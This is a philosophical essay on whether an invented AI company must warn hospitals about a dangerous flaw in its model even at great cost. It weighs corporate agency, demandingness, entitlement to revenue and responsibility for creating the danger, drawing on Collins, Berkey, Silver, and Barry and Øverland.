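A duty to warn may also belong to a company itself rather than to its owners or managers. Some philosophers think no cost to the company could make such a duty too demanding, because limits on how much a duty can require protect only people. The invented firm's loss of $2.5 billion might harm employees, pensioners and customers, and that harm may count for something. But on this view, the firm could not object on its own behalf that the duty to warn the hospitals was too demanding.

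Brian Berkey (2019) and Stephanie Collins, in *How Much Can We Ask of Collective Agents?* (2020), both argue that firms have no claim to the limits that protect persons. Berkey's argument relies on the assumption that firms have no experiences. Collins, who also devised the method for measuring a rescuer's net sacrifice, tries to do without that assumption.

### How a company can have a duty of its own

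An organisation is a collective agent, in Collins's sense, if its members are committed to a shared decision-making procedure that differs from how any of them would decide alone. The procedure might be a vote, an order from the top or an informal habit of talking things over. The people who operate it must also try to keep new decisions consistent with old ones.

Suppose the invented firm's rules require a warning if a three-member committee finds both that a hazard is serious and that a warning would help. The committee votes separately on each question.

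| Member | Is the hazard serious? | Would a warning help? | Would this member choose to warn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lawyer | Yes | No | No |
| Policy director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Under its rules the firm decides to warn, although two of its three members would not have. Christian List and Philip Pettit have shown formally that a group's decisions can differ from its members' views in this way. Collins thinks the firm can have moral duties if such a procedure can also take account of moral considerations.

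It seems that a company's duties can be too demanding. Even Singer, who asks a great deal of individuals, thinks art galleries need not give their proceeds to the poor, because they "were set up for a different purpose". Collins gives the example of a small family-owned petrol station. It would be better for the climate if the station sold sustainable energy, but its margins are slim, switching is expensive, and another petrol station would soon take its place. It seems harsh to insist that the station change anyway and risk going out of business. Anyone who thinks companies can never object that a duty is too demanding has to explain why the duties in these two cases seem to be.

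### Berkey's argument from experience

Some philosophers want the world to do a great deal about problems such as global poverty and climate change without placing very demanding duties on anyone. They hope to do this by giving the duty to a collective, such as a state. Berkey argues that this does not work, because a collective has no grounds for refusing to do whatever would be best from an impartial point of view.

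Berkey argues that nobody is in a position to complain that such a strict duty is too demanding. According to Collins, he reasons that the members cannot combine their separate complaints into one large one because a collective has no experiences, so nobody undergoes the combined loss. Berkey argues that nobody can complain on the collective's behalf either, because he thinks projects and a point of view matter only if whoever has them is conscious, and he denies that collectives are.

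Scheffler's formula lets a rescuer decline when *M* × *c* ≥ *b*, where *c* is the rescuer's loss, *M* is a multiplier that gives that loss extra weight, and *b* is the net gain to everyone else. If *c* is a loss of welfare and a company has no welfare, then *c* is zero, and the company may not decline any rescue that would do net good, however large *M* is. It could still withhold a warning if harms such as layoffs and lost pensions cancelled out the benefit to others, because those harms reduce *b*. But they would count at their ordinary value, without the multiplier applied to a person's own loss.

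One difficulty is that consciousness may not explain why people's projects matter. Suppose a brain injury has left a violinist unable to feel anything about her career, though she remains committed to it. Abandoning it to help strangers would not distress her, yet it still seems permissible for her to refuse. Berkey could reply that she is conscious of other things. That is true, but he would then need to explain why this entitles her to keep a project whose loss she would not feel.

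### Whether a company's deepest aims excuse it

Collins considers whether a company's aims, as opposed to its feelings, could limit what it owes. She asks whether a duty is too demanding when it would frustrate what she calls a permissible deep preference. A preference is deep if the company has long held it, bases many other preferences on it, and regards it as one of its most important. It is permissible if morality, leaving demandingness aside, allows it. A firm's long-standing preference for hiring only white people might be deep, but it would not be permissible.

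For a frontier AI firm, building the most capable models could well be a deep preference. It may date from the firm's founding, and it explains why the firm buys chips and recruits researchers. Wanting good sales next quarter would not be a deep preference. So even if morality did protect a company's deep preferences, that would not excuse the firm from giving most warnings, because a firm that loses 5 per cent of its revenue can go on building models.

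Many philosophers think morality has to leave room for individuals' deep preferences, such as the wish to be a devoted parent. Collins accepts their arguments for the sake of discussion and asks whether they also apply to companies.

Garrett Cullity's argument begins with small favours. If I can easily help you get in touch with a long-lost friend, I ought to. My duty to help implies that you may contact your friend, even if you could be doing something more useful for the world. If you may pursue that kind of project, consistency requires that I may too.

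Collins replies that we do not think of companies as owing one another this kind of help. Technology companies may have to share code, and large firms may have to refrain from competing with small ones, but these legal duties exist because they benefit society. An employer may have to give parental leave, which helps someone with a personal project. But Cullity's argument permits one to pursue only projects similar to those one must help others with, and a company can't raise children.

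She may be too quick to say that nobody has to help an organisation with its projects. Lovett and Riedener, in *Group agents and moral status*, describe a successful lawyer who grew up in the Galveston Orphans Home. The home has run short of money and asks the lawyer for help, and its request seems reasonable even if everyone who looked after the lawyer has left. But this is a debt of gratitude, and Cullity's argument depends on a duty to help strangers. Few people would think that a passer-by had even a slight duty to help an AI company gain market share.

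Collins also rejects an argument from fairness that she draws from Liam Murphy. She then turns to the defence of personal projects by Scheffler and Williams, who thought that a person's most basic projects give them a reason to go on living. A company also has plans and commitments, so perhaps it deserves the same latitude.

Berkey would answer that companies are not conscious. Collins does not rely on their being conscious, because neither Scheffler nor Williams appeals to consciousness. Williams even complained that utilitarianism was too concerned with producing good feelings. Collins reads both of them as valuing agency.

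Collins objects that a company gets its aims from a decision procedure that other people designed and imposed on it when they created it. The company's members keep the procedure going, but the company had no part in establishing it. Parents influence their children heavily, but they cannot install a procedure that will settle what their children care about. A child's agency develops gradually, through dealings with the world, and Collins thinks people arrive at their convictions by no procedure at all. She concludes that people have fuller agency over their projects than companies have over theirs, so we have less reason to protect a company's projects.

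Collins argues that a company can have duties despite its limited agency. It only needs to be able to make decisions that respond to moral considerations, even if other people gave it that ability.

This argument has two weaknesses. A project seems to keep its claim to protection even if someone else chose it. A pianist whose parents chose her career before she was born, and trained her for nothing else, has as much right to refuse to give it up as a pianist who discovered music on her own. Collins could reply that the first pianist came to endorse her career in her own way. But a company can also reconsider the aims its founders gave it, and may have replaced its whole board several times since then.

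Her conclusion also goes further than her argument. If a company's agency is less full than a person's, we have what she calls "weaker reason" to value its projects, but that is still some reason. Yet she concludes that morality may override them freely, mainly because she can find no other argument for protecting them. A more cautious conclusion would be that a company's own aims count for little rather than nothing, though the practical difference is small when a warning could save lives.

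### Pleading inability

The only excuse Collins allows companies in their own right is that they are unable to do what morality would otherwise require. She treats this as separate from the complaint that morality demands too much. If I cannot swim, I have no duty to swim out to a drowning child, because I am unable to do it rather than because it would demand too much of me.

What a company can do depends on its constitution. Collins uses the word broadly, to cover how the company makes decisions and any ends it cannot currently help pursuing. Her example is a basketball team started by some friends, who decide things by talking until they agree. The team exists to play basketball, so it can't have a duty to knit blankets this afternoon. Over a longer period, though, the friends could agree to turn it into a knitting circle, even if that meant ending the team and starting a new group.

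Most inabilities of this kind are temporary, because most organisations have rules for changing their rules. An organisation that cannot do something now may be able to take a step now that will let it do so later, and if it will still be worth doing then, the duty remains. Collins compares such an organisation to a racist colleague who cannot shed his prejudices overnight. Nobody thinks this releases him from the duty to shed them.

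On her account, neither the art gallery nor the petrol station could transform itself within weeks, and we mistake that short-term inability for a permanent excuse. We may also be thinking of the family that owns the petrol station, whose hardship is real but counts as a cost to private individuals. Her explanation fits the petrol station better than the gallery. A gallery could donate to a famine charity tomorrow if its rules allowed it, and many people would still say that it need not. A better explanation may be that an organisation's purpose limits how much of its money it must divert to other causes. But that purpose would not excuse a gallery for keeping quiet if it knew that its own sculpture was about to fall on people in a park.

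Collins's main corporate example is ExxonMobil. Someone might say that the company exists to sell oil, so it cannot have a duty to move entirely into sustainable energy. She has two replies:

- The company's way of making decisions includes its informal culture as well as its board meetings. Managers and shareholders can complain after meetings and argue for change, and this may lead them to revise the formal procedures.
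- Its basic end may be to supply energy, with selling oil merely a deep preference about how to do it. ExxonMobil has experimented with biofuels, wind and solar power. Collins takes this as evidence that nothing in its constitution ever prevented it from pursuing sustainable energy.

A company that puts a small part of its budget into biofuels has given rather thin evidence that it could survive on biofuels alone. But Collins asks only whether the company is able to try. If ExxonMobil could decide to change and begin to carry out the decision, it is able to try, even if the attempt would ruin it. Collins therefore asks a great deal of companies, since she does not count financial ruin as inability.

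### Whether anything in an AI firm's constitution prevents a warning

Issuing a warning is much easier than switching from oil to sustainable energy. The invented firm only needs to tell the hospitals, or the authorities responsible for their security, what it has found. It does not need a new business or new skills, and a firm that has published a security notice has already done something similar.

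A firm's basic ends are unlikely to prevent it from warning either. Anthropic's charter commits it to a public benefit, so it would be hard to argue that it is unable to tell hospitals about a dangerous model. A firm whose only end is profit is a harder case. But even that firm could warn whenever silence would cost it more than warning, so it has the ability to warn and lacks only the inclination to issue expensive warnings. On Collins's account, a strong preference for profit is no more an inability than the racist colleague's prejudice is.

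A more realistic obstacle is how the firm makes decisions. Perhaps only the full board can approve a public statement about a hazard, and it will not meet for three weeks. Or the engineers who found the hazard may have no way to report it to anyone with the authority to act. The firm might then be unable to warn anyone today, but its executives can call an emergency meeting, and the firm can set up a reporting channel before the next hazard appears. Hazards are foreseeable in this industry, so a firm that repeatedly claimed it was unable to warn would be relying on its own failure to prepare.

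Anthropic's division of control does not obviously prevent it from giving a costly warning, since public investors would not need to approve one. The trust's directors and the founders might disagree, which could delay the warning. Many companies also sign confidentiality agreements that forbid them to disclose what customers tell them. A firm can still break such an agreement, though doing so may be unlawful or expensive.

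Collins thinks that when an organisation's constitution rules out an action, the duty may fall on others nearby, including members acting outside their official roles. So if a company really were unable to warn the hospitals, an engineer who knew about the hazard might have to tell them herself. If that would end her career, she, unlike the company, could object that it asked too much of her.

Collins's principle of assistance counts costs to the agent, whether the agent is an individual or a collective. This is compatible with her view of firms if the principle is about weighing one use of resources against another. A firm's expenses can make a rescue a poor use of resources, for example when the same money would save more people elsewhere. The firm then has a reason to save those people instead, but no permission to keep the money.

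### The argument for parity

Five years earlier, Collins had defended the opposite position. In *Collectives' and Individuals' Obligations*, Collins and Lawford-Smith (2015) argue that groups and individuals can have the same kinds of obligation, and that an obligation is no more or less binding when a group has it.

A company exists for a particular purpose, so it might seem wrong to ask as much of it as of a person. On that view, an oil company would have no duty to switch to green energy, since that is not its purpose. But a company doesn't feel despair or loss when it gives up its purpose, so it might instead seem right to ask more of it than of a person.

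Collins and Lawford-Smith think that neither reason separates groups from individuals. Individuals also have what they call constitutive ends, such as being an excellent teacher or keeping lifelong friendships, and they hold that morality cannot override the permissible constitutive ends of individuals or groups. They also argue that some individuals do not feel such losses, and that a group's members often do, as many football supporters would be miserable if their team abandoned its basic aims.

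They also anticipate part of Collins's later argument when they consider the objection that individuals have more control over their aims than companies do. They reply that people choose their deepest aims less freely than we like to think, and that many companies do change theirs. I find this more convincing than Collins's claim that a company's origin makes its aims less its own.

The reply about feelings is less successful. The supporters' misery would be a cost to them even if the football club had no moral importance. It is also not enough that a few individuals do not feel the loss of their ends. Collins and Lawford-Smith say that when a demand becomes excessive depends partly on whether the agent can feel it. If almost all people can and no company can, then on their own account we may usually ask more of companies, though not simply because companies are groups.

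Giving firms the same excuses as individuals would do little for the hypothetical firm. An individual who could save hospital patients by giving up 5 per cent of a year's income would have little excuse for refusing. The argument for parity helps a firm only if the warning would destroy the purposes that define it.

### Whether a company matters morally for its own sake

A company might have a stronger claim to these limits if things could be good or bad for it in a way that mattered morally. Nearly everyone who writes about group agency denies that they can. Avia Pasternak accepts that companies are moral agents but argues that they should not have rights independent of people's. Kendy Hess gives the usual reason, that rights protect beings vulnerable to experiences such as hunger and humiliation.

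*Denying Corporate Rights and Punishing Corporate Wrongs* describes the worry behind much of this debate. If companies are not moral agents, we cannot blame them for their wrongs, but if they are, we may have to grant them moral rights. Thomas Donaldson tried to avoid both results by treating companies as moral agents that are not moral persons. Pasternak's position is similar, and it fits the view that a firm can have a duty to give a warning without having a person's excuses for not giving one.

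Silver (2018), in *Can a Corporation be Worthy of Moral Consideration?*, argues that this combination is unstable. He tests companies against five accounts of what makes something matter morally, and thinks anyone who believes in corporate agency should accept that companies satisfy, or may satisfy, all five.

| What a being needs in order to matter | Why a company might qualify |
|---|---|
| Ends of its own | Profit and growth are good for it, and heavy debts are bad for it |
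| The ability to reason about what to do | Its decision procedure weighs reasons for and against |
| The ability to care about something | Its values guide whom it hires and what it invests in |
| Pleasure and pain | It reacts to failure with layoffs, and to winning an award with champagne for the staff |
| Conscious experience | It plans and responds much as conscious beings do, and we could not easily tell if it were conscious |

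Silver argues that we are badly placed to rule out consciousness in companies, because they are so unlike us, and that we would be wronging a whole class of beings if we denied it mistakenly. He does not claim to have proved that companies are conscious. He also complains that his opponents have hardly argued for their view that companies lack consciousness. List and Pettit say in an endnote to their book on group agency that they are taking that view as a working assumption.

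The complaint is fair, so the near-consensus is weaker evidence than it looks. Takahashi (2026) observes that philosophers have paid surprisingly little attention even to whether groups have well-being. But Silver's rows on pleasure and consciousness are not very persuasive, because a thermostat also reacts when things go wrong, and the champagne gives pleasure to the people who drink it rather than to the company. His argument also depends on a theory of mind. Someone who found it absurd that a company could suffer might reject that theory and still hold that companies can make decisions and have duties.

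Other writers reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. *Do Corporations Deserve Moral Consideration?* (2025) rejects Silver's appeal to sentience and bases a company's moral standing on intelligence tied to preferences. Collins, in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, now argues that groups acquire something like sentience from their members. She concludes that groups can have a few moral rights that are not justified by anyone else's rights or interests, although these rights exist only because of what people think and do.

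None of these positions permits a company to keep quiet about a hazard. A right protects its holder from certain kinds of treatment, and a person's right not to be robbed does not settle how much that person must spend on saving others. If the firm had moral standing, its losses would count as losses to someone, but it would still have to show that they were large enough to excuse its silence.

Silver does not expect companies to have many of the rights that people have, because companies do not value the same things. He suggests they may value secure assets, intellectual property and returns to shareholders, all of which the law already protects. But they do not seem to value staying alive, since a company may readily agree to a takeover that will break it up if the price is right. Silver thinks this could explain why dissolving a company does not seem regrettable in the way an animal's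 death does.

### A warning that would bankrupt the firm

Suppose the warning would cost the invented firm far more than $2.5 billion. Nearly all its customers would leave, its lenders would demand repayment, and it would close within a year. If the firm does not warn anyone, the attacks on the hospitals can be expected to kill fifty patients.

The closure does not excuse the firm on either Berkey's view or Collins's. According to Berkey, the firm has no welfare to lose, and by Collins's test it is able to issue the warning before it runs out of money. Collins accepts that a duty can require an organisation to end its own existence. Her example is the Mafia, which she thinks ought to dissolve itself if its decision procedures make that possible. The Mafia is an easy case because its purpose is criminal, so a company whose products are mostly useful is a better test.

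Parity is more favourable to the firm. Most principles of rescue let a stranger refuse to die for someone else. Bankruptcy would destroy the firm's constitutive ends. If that is like a person's death, the firm could refuse to give a warning that would bankrupt it, at least if it had done nothing to create the danger. This firm released the model, so it might have to accept bankruptcy anyway.

The argument depends almost entirely on comparing the firm's closure with death, because the firm is excused only if its survival, like a person's, is something nobody may ask it to give up. Suppose we instead treat the closure as a very serious harm, equal to one death, and use a multiplier of thirty, the top of the range Hurka gives for the loss of both legs. Then *M* × *c* is 30, which is less than the fifty lives at stake, so the firm must warn. If we also think there is only a one in ten chance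 that a company can be harmed at all, and reduce its loss accordingly, the figure falls to 3.

There is little reason to think that a firm has a claim to the limits that protect persons. Lovett and Riedener imagine a lawyer for Standard Oil, the oil monopoly that American courts broke up in 1911, pleading that the company has a right to life like any human being. They think the plea is as absurd as it sounds, because the company has no welfare and therefore no interest in continuing to exist. John D. Rockefeller did have an interest in its survival, since it was his great project. But competitors had an interest in not being driven out of business by underhand methods, and consumers had an interest in paying less for oil. If cheaper oil can help justify breaking up a company, saving fifty lives can surely justify a warning that would close one.

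Bankruptcy also differs from the end of a company. A bankrupt company may keep operating under new owners after its shareholders have lost everything. A profitable company may disappear in a takeover that makes its shareholders rich. Most people would feel sorrier for the shareholders in the first case than for the company in the second. This suggests that when bankruptcy seems too much to ask of a company, we are mainly concerned for the people involved.

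People could suffer serious losses. Employees might lose their jobs, and retired staff might lose pensions the company had promised them. Customers who had built their work around its models, possibly including hospitals, would have to find replacements. Collins treats such losses as costs to third parties, which may still be heavy enough to cancel a duty.

Lovett and Riedener identify a less obvious loss. They think people have an interest in doing things well together, especially as part of a successful organisation, because organisations can do things that no individual could, such as looking after thousands of orphans over a century. Taking part is good for people only if they do so willingly. Researchers who had spent ten years building an AI company and believed in its work would therefore lose something when it closed, even if they all found better-paid jobs the next day.

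I think this is a real loss, and it explains why the end of a good organisation can be sad in a way that the end of a brand is not. But the researchers could join another organisation, while the patients would have no second chance. The loss could more easily justify a duty to help the company survive, perhaps with public money, than justify silence.

The strongest reason against a warning that would ruin the firm may be the loss to public safety. The dangerous model is already in use, and the firm probably knows better than anyone how to limit the damage. If it closes, nobody may be left to repair the model or watch for misuse, and a buyer could acquire its other models without the staff who understood their risks. These would be good reasons to warn the hospitals privately first and to arrange for someone else to take over the safety work. They would justify silence only if the closure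 were likely to cause more harm than the attacks, and the firm's excuse would then be other people's safety rather than its own sacrifice.

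## The view that a loss counts only if the firm was entitled to the gain

Someone could accept that a company's losses sometimes limit what it must do and still deny that the invented firm can use its lost sales as an excuse. Some losses don't seem to count as excuses because whoever suffers them had no right to the gain. *Internalization and Moral Demands*, a philosophy paper on how to measure the burden of a duty, gives the example of a thief who stole out of extreme poverty. It doesn't seem too much to ask him to return the goods, but it might be too much to ask someone else to give the same amount of their own money to famine relief.

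When a firm hides a hazard, some customers buy a product that they would have refused if they had known what the firm knew. The firm is not stealing, since customers agree to pay and usually get a product that works. But if it was never entitled to those sales, the $2 billion that it expects to lose by warning may excuse very little.

### Three baselines for the lost sales

Suppose the invented firm took in $40 billion last year. It expects to take in $44 billion next year if it keeps quiet and $42 billion if it warns the hospitals. The cost of the warning depends on the baseline.

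| Baseline | Sales on that baseline | Sales after a warning | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the firm would earn next year by staying silent | $44 billion | $42 billion | $2 billion |
| What it earned last year | $40 billion | $42 billion | None |
| What it would earn next year from buyers who knew of the hazard | $42 billion | $42 billion | None |

Collins compares acting with not acting, so her baseline is what the firm would earn by staying silent. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, Murphy uses a similar baseline, which he calls the factual status quo. According to *Internalization and Moral Demands*, this baseline takes people's situation as given and counts any loss they suffer only because they comply with morality, whether or not they fairly acquired what they have.

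Last year's sales are a poor baseline for measuring what a warning costs, although they are a known figure and the other two baselines are estimates. By that measure, a fast-growing firm would hardly ever lose anything by warning, and a failing firm could blame the warning for a decline that was coming anyway.

If the baseline is what the firm would earn from informed buyers, the warning causes no loss. It tells buyers about the hazard, so sales after the warning match that baseline. The extra $2 billion in the firm's forecast depended on buyers not knowing.

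In practice a small loss would probably remain. Some customers will misunderstand the warning and leave even though the hazard doesn't affect them, or will assume that a firm with one known flaw has many others. If such mistakes account for $0.3 billion of the lost sales, well-informed buyers would have spent $42.3 billion, and the firm can fairly count the $0.3 billion as a loss.

It is also debatable which buyers had a claim to know about the hazard. A hospital that pays for a model without knowing that outsiders can use it to shut down the hospital's network has a strong complaint against the seller. A law firm that uses the same model to summarise contracts gets what it paid for, so it is less obvious that the seller has no right to the law firm's fees. Friedman's rule against deception would cover both customers if the seller had told them that the model was safe for everyone. If the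 seller had said nothing about safety, refusing to count the loss of the law firm's fees would require a broader principle, perhaps that nobody may profit from concealing a danger to other people.

### Lost revenue and lost profit

Even compared with staying silent, the firm loses less profit than revenue. If it saves 60 cents in computing and support for every dollar of lost sales, it loses 40 cents of profit on each dollar, or $0.8 billion in total. With $0.5 billion in legal costs, the warning costs $1.3 billion, about half the total when lost revenue is counted instead of lost profit.

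If the $1 billion expected cost of silence already accounts for the firm's savings, subtracting it leaves a net sacrifice of only $0.3 billion.

The relevant profit margin is the one on the lost sales, which can differ greatly from the firm's overall margin. A firm that spends heavily on research may make no profit, but each lost sale still leaves it poorer because its research spending stays the same. The firm may also save less than 60 cents on each dollar of lost sales if it has committed to renting chips for years ahead, since it must pay for them whether or not it has customers. If it saved only 20 cents, its lost profit would be $1.6 billion.

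### Objections to the entitlement test

One might object that a loss of welfare is a loss whatever its source. *Internalization and Moral Demands* describes a serial killer who gets great pleasure from murder. He would give something up by stopping, even though he should never have had the pleasure. A more troubling example is Mary, whose son is dying of kidney failure. She meets a healthy orphan whose organs would save her son and four other children. She must not kill the orphan, but it is very hard to believe that she loses nothing by sparing him. According to the paper, this is one of Murphy's reasons for preferring the factual baseline. Caring for a severely ill relative can also make someone's life much harder, and that hardship is real even though morality requires the care.

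Defenders of the entitlement view can accept that Mary's loss is terrible and still hold that it gives her no permission to kill. Likewise, the invented firm's shareholders are poorer when its sales fall, but their loss may not excuse leaving the hospitals in danger. This version of the view is more plausible than the claim that there is no loss, and it is enough for an argument for warning. Under it, the last row of the table estimates how much of the loss could excuse silence.

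A more serious objection is that the test is circular. The firm is entitled to the revenue from silence only if it may stay silent, and the size of the cost was supposed to help decide whether it may. Dismissing the lost revenue because the firm ought to have warned therefore assumes the conclusion. *Internalization and Moral Demands* attributes a general form of this worry to Murphy: if a moral view sets the baseline for measuring its own demands, those demands will always seem small. He also worries that people disagree about what minimal morality includes, so the test may give no answer in the disputed cases where it would be most useful.

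One reply is that complaints about cost always depend on some prior moral assumption. Sobel, in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, imagines that Sally will die unless Joe gives her a kidney. Sally loses more if Joe need not give it than Joe loses if he must, yet people who complain that morality is too demanding count only his loss. The size of the losses can't explain this, so these people must be relying on another moral assumption.

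In *The Implications of Failing to Assist*, Barry and Øverland (2014) assume that the rescuer's possessions rightfully belong to the rescuer. They acknowledge this at the end of the article and question whether it is true of wealthy people today. So critics of business did not bring the idea of entitlement into the debate from outside. But this shows only that both sides rely on moral assumptions, not that the assumptions behind the entitlement test are correct.

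A better reply bases entitlement on something other than the duty to warn. Sellers have a duty not to deceive buyers, whatever they owe to strangers in danger. A firm is not entitled to revenue that depends on breaking that duty, and saying so is not circular. The argument is strong for the hospitals that buy the model and for anyone the firm has assured of its safety. It is much weaker for the law firm. Showing that the loss of those fees does not excuse silence either requires a different reason, such as the AI firm's part in creating the danger.

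### Having created the danger

Barry and Øverland think that people who create a danger, even if only through recklessness or negligence, owe more than bystanders do, and that others could force them to make large sacrifices.

Barry (2019), in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, explains the difference with the idea of "giving rise to cost". A person gives rise to cost when, because of where they are or what they do, someone else suffers a serious deprivation. The test is whether the victim would have been fine if the person had been absent. If so, the victim has a powerful complaint: "I would be all right if you had not been here." The victim can't say this to a bystander, whose absence would have made things no better.

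In one of Barry's examples, someone who negligently knocks another person into a pool must make very large sacrifices, if necessary, to get them out. A bystander hears what sounds like a struggle in the water but negligently fails to investigate or give a warning. This bystander has also done wrong but does not seem required to sacrifice as much.

Outsiders are using the invented firm's model to attack hospitals, which makes the firm what Barry calls an enabler. His example is a rich country that sells arms to a dictatorship, which uses them to terrorise its own people. Enablers give rise to cost, as do those who do the harm themselves, and he thinks knowingly giving others the means to do harm is a particularly bad way of contributing to it.

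If nobody could have foreseen the flaw, the firm was an innocent contributor when it released the model. If it keeps selling the model after discovering the flaw, it knowingly supplies the means of attack. Its duty becomes stricter from the day of discovery, and its claim to revenue is weakest for sales made after that day.

A manager might answer that the attackers could have used another company's model just as easily, so the hospitals would be no safer if the firm had never existed. Barry considers a similar case, in which ten people separately tip waste into a river and the water poisons Sally. Any five loads would have killed her, so no single person's load made a difference. All ten are still responsible, and it would be absurd for each to escape responsibility by pointing to the others.

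He does think their reasons for holding back are somewhat weaker than if every load had been necessary. Susan, one of the ten, may add her waste if this is the only way to save two other people, but she could not do so if Sally's death depended on her load. If she adds it to keep her job, though, she still owes Sally compensation. So the manager's answer reduces what the firm must bear, but the firm must still bear more than a bystander must.

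Barry and Øverland give no figure for the cost that someone who contributed to the danger must bear, describing it only as "quite high". A net sacrifice of $0.3 billion, for a firm with sales of $40 billion, seems well below any such limit.

### A business that makes warnings expensive

Some firms might arrange their affairs so that any warning would be disastrous for them. For example, one might earn nearly all its revenue from a single model, promise large refunds if it ever withdraws the model, and have loans that fall due if sales drop. It could then say truthfully that it cannot afford to warn anyone. Barry and Øverland's ideas of undue risk and cost sharing help explain why this may not be a good excuse.

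Barry and Øverland use undue risk to explain why Bob must let the train destroy the Bugatti that holds his savings. They note that cars are easily damaged and attract thieves, and that Bob drove this one around and left it parked outside. He may not have wronged anyone, but he was so imprudent that he arguably has no right to protect his savings if a child will die as a result. They add that very expensive cars are unfair to other drivers. Someone in an old Mazda might choose to damage her own car badly rather than slightly dent a Bugatti, because the dent would cost more to repair.

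Cost sharing matters when Bob has done nothing imprudent, for example if he can turn the avalanche away from the child only by losing his house. Barry and Øverland use David Miller's distinction between immediate and final responsibility for a cost. Bob may have to give up the house at first if other people will compensate him later.

People who could repay Bob may have to offer more than their fair share before they can blame him for refusing. Suppose that Alice and 99 others could contribute, but only Alice is willing. Her fair share is one hundredth of the loss, and Barry and Øverland think that she can't blame Bob for saving his house if she offers only that. She would have to offer half, so that she and Bob shared the loss equally. They could then both blame everyone else.

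Undue risk seems to apply well to the firm with a single model. Suppose a more careful competitor faces the same hazard. It has kept money in reserve, and its contracts let it suspend a dangerous service, so a warning would cost it $0.5 billion, while the careless firm would lose $6 billion. If only the size of the loss mattered, the careless firm would have the better excuse, and companies would have a reason to plan badly. Flaws in AI models are foreseeable, so a firm that stakes everything on never having to disclose one has taken a risk much like Bob's.

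*Internalization and Moral Demands* describes a society of Norwegians who grow up believing that they should give 60 per cent of their income to starving people abroad. They plan their lives around the remaining 40 per cent and hardly notice the rule, which would greatly disrupt most other people's lives. So on the factual baseline, the burden of a duty depends partly on what people are used to. Murphy prefers that baseline, but he thinks the complaint that morality demands too much does little more than affirm the status quo.

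The paper also suggests comparing whole lives, each lived under a different moral rule from the start. For companies, this would mean comparing a firm that had always planned to disclose hazards with one that had always planned to hide them. The first would probably be a little less profitable, but the difference might be far smaller than what a sudden warning would cost a firm that had never prepared for one.

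If a government or an industry fund repaid a prudent firm most of its lost profit, the firm would have to give warnings that would otherwise be too expensive to require. A careless firm would have a weaker claim on the fund. Barry says that people who expose their assets to undue risk have a weaker claim to compensation, though he does not think others should necessarily leave them with the whole loss. A firm that created the danger would also have a weaker claim than Bob, who did not start the avalanche.

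Critics doubt that undue risk explains the Bugatti case. Lippert-Rasmussen (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on Singer and assistance-based duties*, changes the story so that Bob has insured the car against theft and similar risks and has compensated everyone for the costs it imposes on them. Bob's duty to sacrifice the car seems no weaker. Lippert-Rasmussen also changes the case in which Bob could pay for a neighbour's operation with a click of his mouse. He thinks Bob must pay if the sick boy is an orphan bitten by a poisonous spider, even though it will take most of Bob's savings. He suspects people excuse Bob in the original case because they think the boy's parents should have provided for him.

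If this is right, Moderate itself may be too lenient. Barry is not persuaded, because he doubts that Bob must give up his savings for the orphan if he knows that nobody will repay him. In a similar case from Bashshar Haydar, Ali, who has been perfectly prudent, is fleeing Aleppo with everything he owns in his car and can save a child only by losing the car and its contents. Barry similarly thinks Ali may refuse unless others will restore nearly all of his wealth. He concedes to another critic, Laura Valentini, that Moderate is incomplete until someone settles how to measure costs.

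The dispute rests largely on conflicting intuitions and is hard to settle, but it makes little difference to a careless firm. If the critics are right, rescuers in general must bear more than Moderate requires, so the firm's excuse is weak whether or not it took an undue risk. If Barry and Øverland are right, taking an undue risk weakens the firm's excuse. The dispute matters most for a prudent firm that did not create the danger but would lose a great deal by warning.

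### Warning late

A firm that has kept quiet for some time may find that a warning now costs far more than it would have at first. Barry and Øverland argue that an earlier failure to help can raise the cost a person is required to bear to help later. Suppose Bill is required to give up as much as 10 units of well-being to save a drowning child, and could save her by throwing a float, which would lose him only 1 unit. He does nothing, and the child drifts into rough water, where the float is no longer available and he would lose 15 units by rescuing her.

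If Bill had only just arrived, he could refuse. But he is now partly responsible for the child's situation, and it would be unfair for her to bear the whole cost of his delay. The obvious calculation starts with his shortfall, the difference between what he had to bear and what the rescue would have cost:

10 − 1 = 9.

Adding this to the original limit gives a new limit of

10 + 9 = 19,

which is more than 15, so Bill must go in.

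Barry and Øverland think this sum is too crude. If the first rescue had cost exactly 10 units, the shortfall would be zero and Bill's failure would make no difference to what he owed later, which seems wrong. The sum also seems too lenient when the first rescue would have cost almost nothing. If Bill could have saved the child by pressing a button on his boat but preferred to go on drinking his tea, the sum would only double his limit, and they think he would owe a great deal more than that. They don't offer a better formula, but they suggest that the required cost should not ordinarily exceed what is at stake for the person in need, however often the rescuer has failed.

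Suppose the invented firm found the flaw in January, when it could have told the hospitals privately for $0.1 billion. By June, attackers have found it too, and only a public warning costing $2.5 billion will work. Even if a bystander would never have to bear more than $1 billion, the firm could hardly use that limit as an excuse in June. The simple sum would raise the limit to $1.9 billion, still too low to require the warning. If that seems too generous to a firm that refused to spend $0.1 billion in January, that is a reason to agree that the sum is too crude. Some of the June cost may also come from customers angry about the delay, a loss the firm brought on itself.

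The firm's reason for keeping quiet also matters. Barry and Øverland would not raise the required cost for someone who did not know about the danger and could not reasonably have known. Even slight confusion about whether a rescue would work greatly reduces the cost that others may force a person to bear. Delaying a rescue is not wrong if the delay does not add to the danger or distress, but it can still make the duty more demanding, because the rescuer chose to wait.

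Most delays in warning fail that condition, because they leave the hospitals exposed. A short delay may meet it if a public announcement would alert attackers before a repair was ready. Costs the firm has already borne in trying to help may also count in its favour, for example if it wrote to the hospitals in January and nobody read the message.

### A flaw in someone else's model

If the firm finds the flaw while testing a rival's model, it is much closer to the passer-by at the pond. It did not give rise to the danger, so on Barry and Øverland's view it has to bear only a moderate cost. Its revenue doesn't depend on its customers' ignorance of a flaw in its product, so there is less reason to discount its losses. But it will usually have fewer losses to cite, since a warning about a rival's model need not drive away its own customers and may bring new ones.

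Barry and Øverland compare Bill, who knows he could easily save a child from a river and refuses, with Anne, who innocently caused the child to fall in and doesn't know it. If someone must bear a cost to save the child, they think it should be Bill. Similarly, a firm that finds a flaw in a rival's model and hides it could owe the hospitals more than the rival that released the model in good faith.

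The two situations can occur together when firms share technology. Suppose ten firms have built their models with the same flawed software, and attackers could use any of the ten models. Like Susan at the river, the firm that discovers the flaw has contributed to the danger, though the hospitals would be no safer without that firm's model. It therefore owes more than a bystander does, but so do the other nine once they know.

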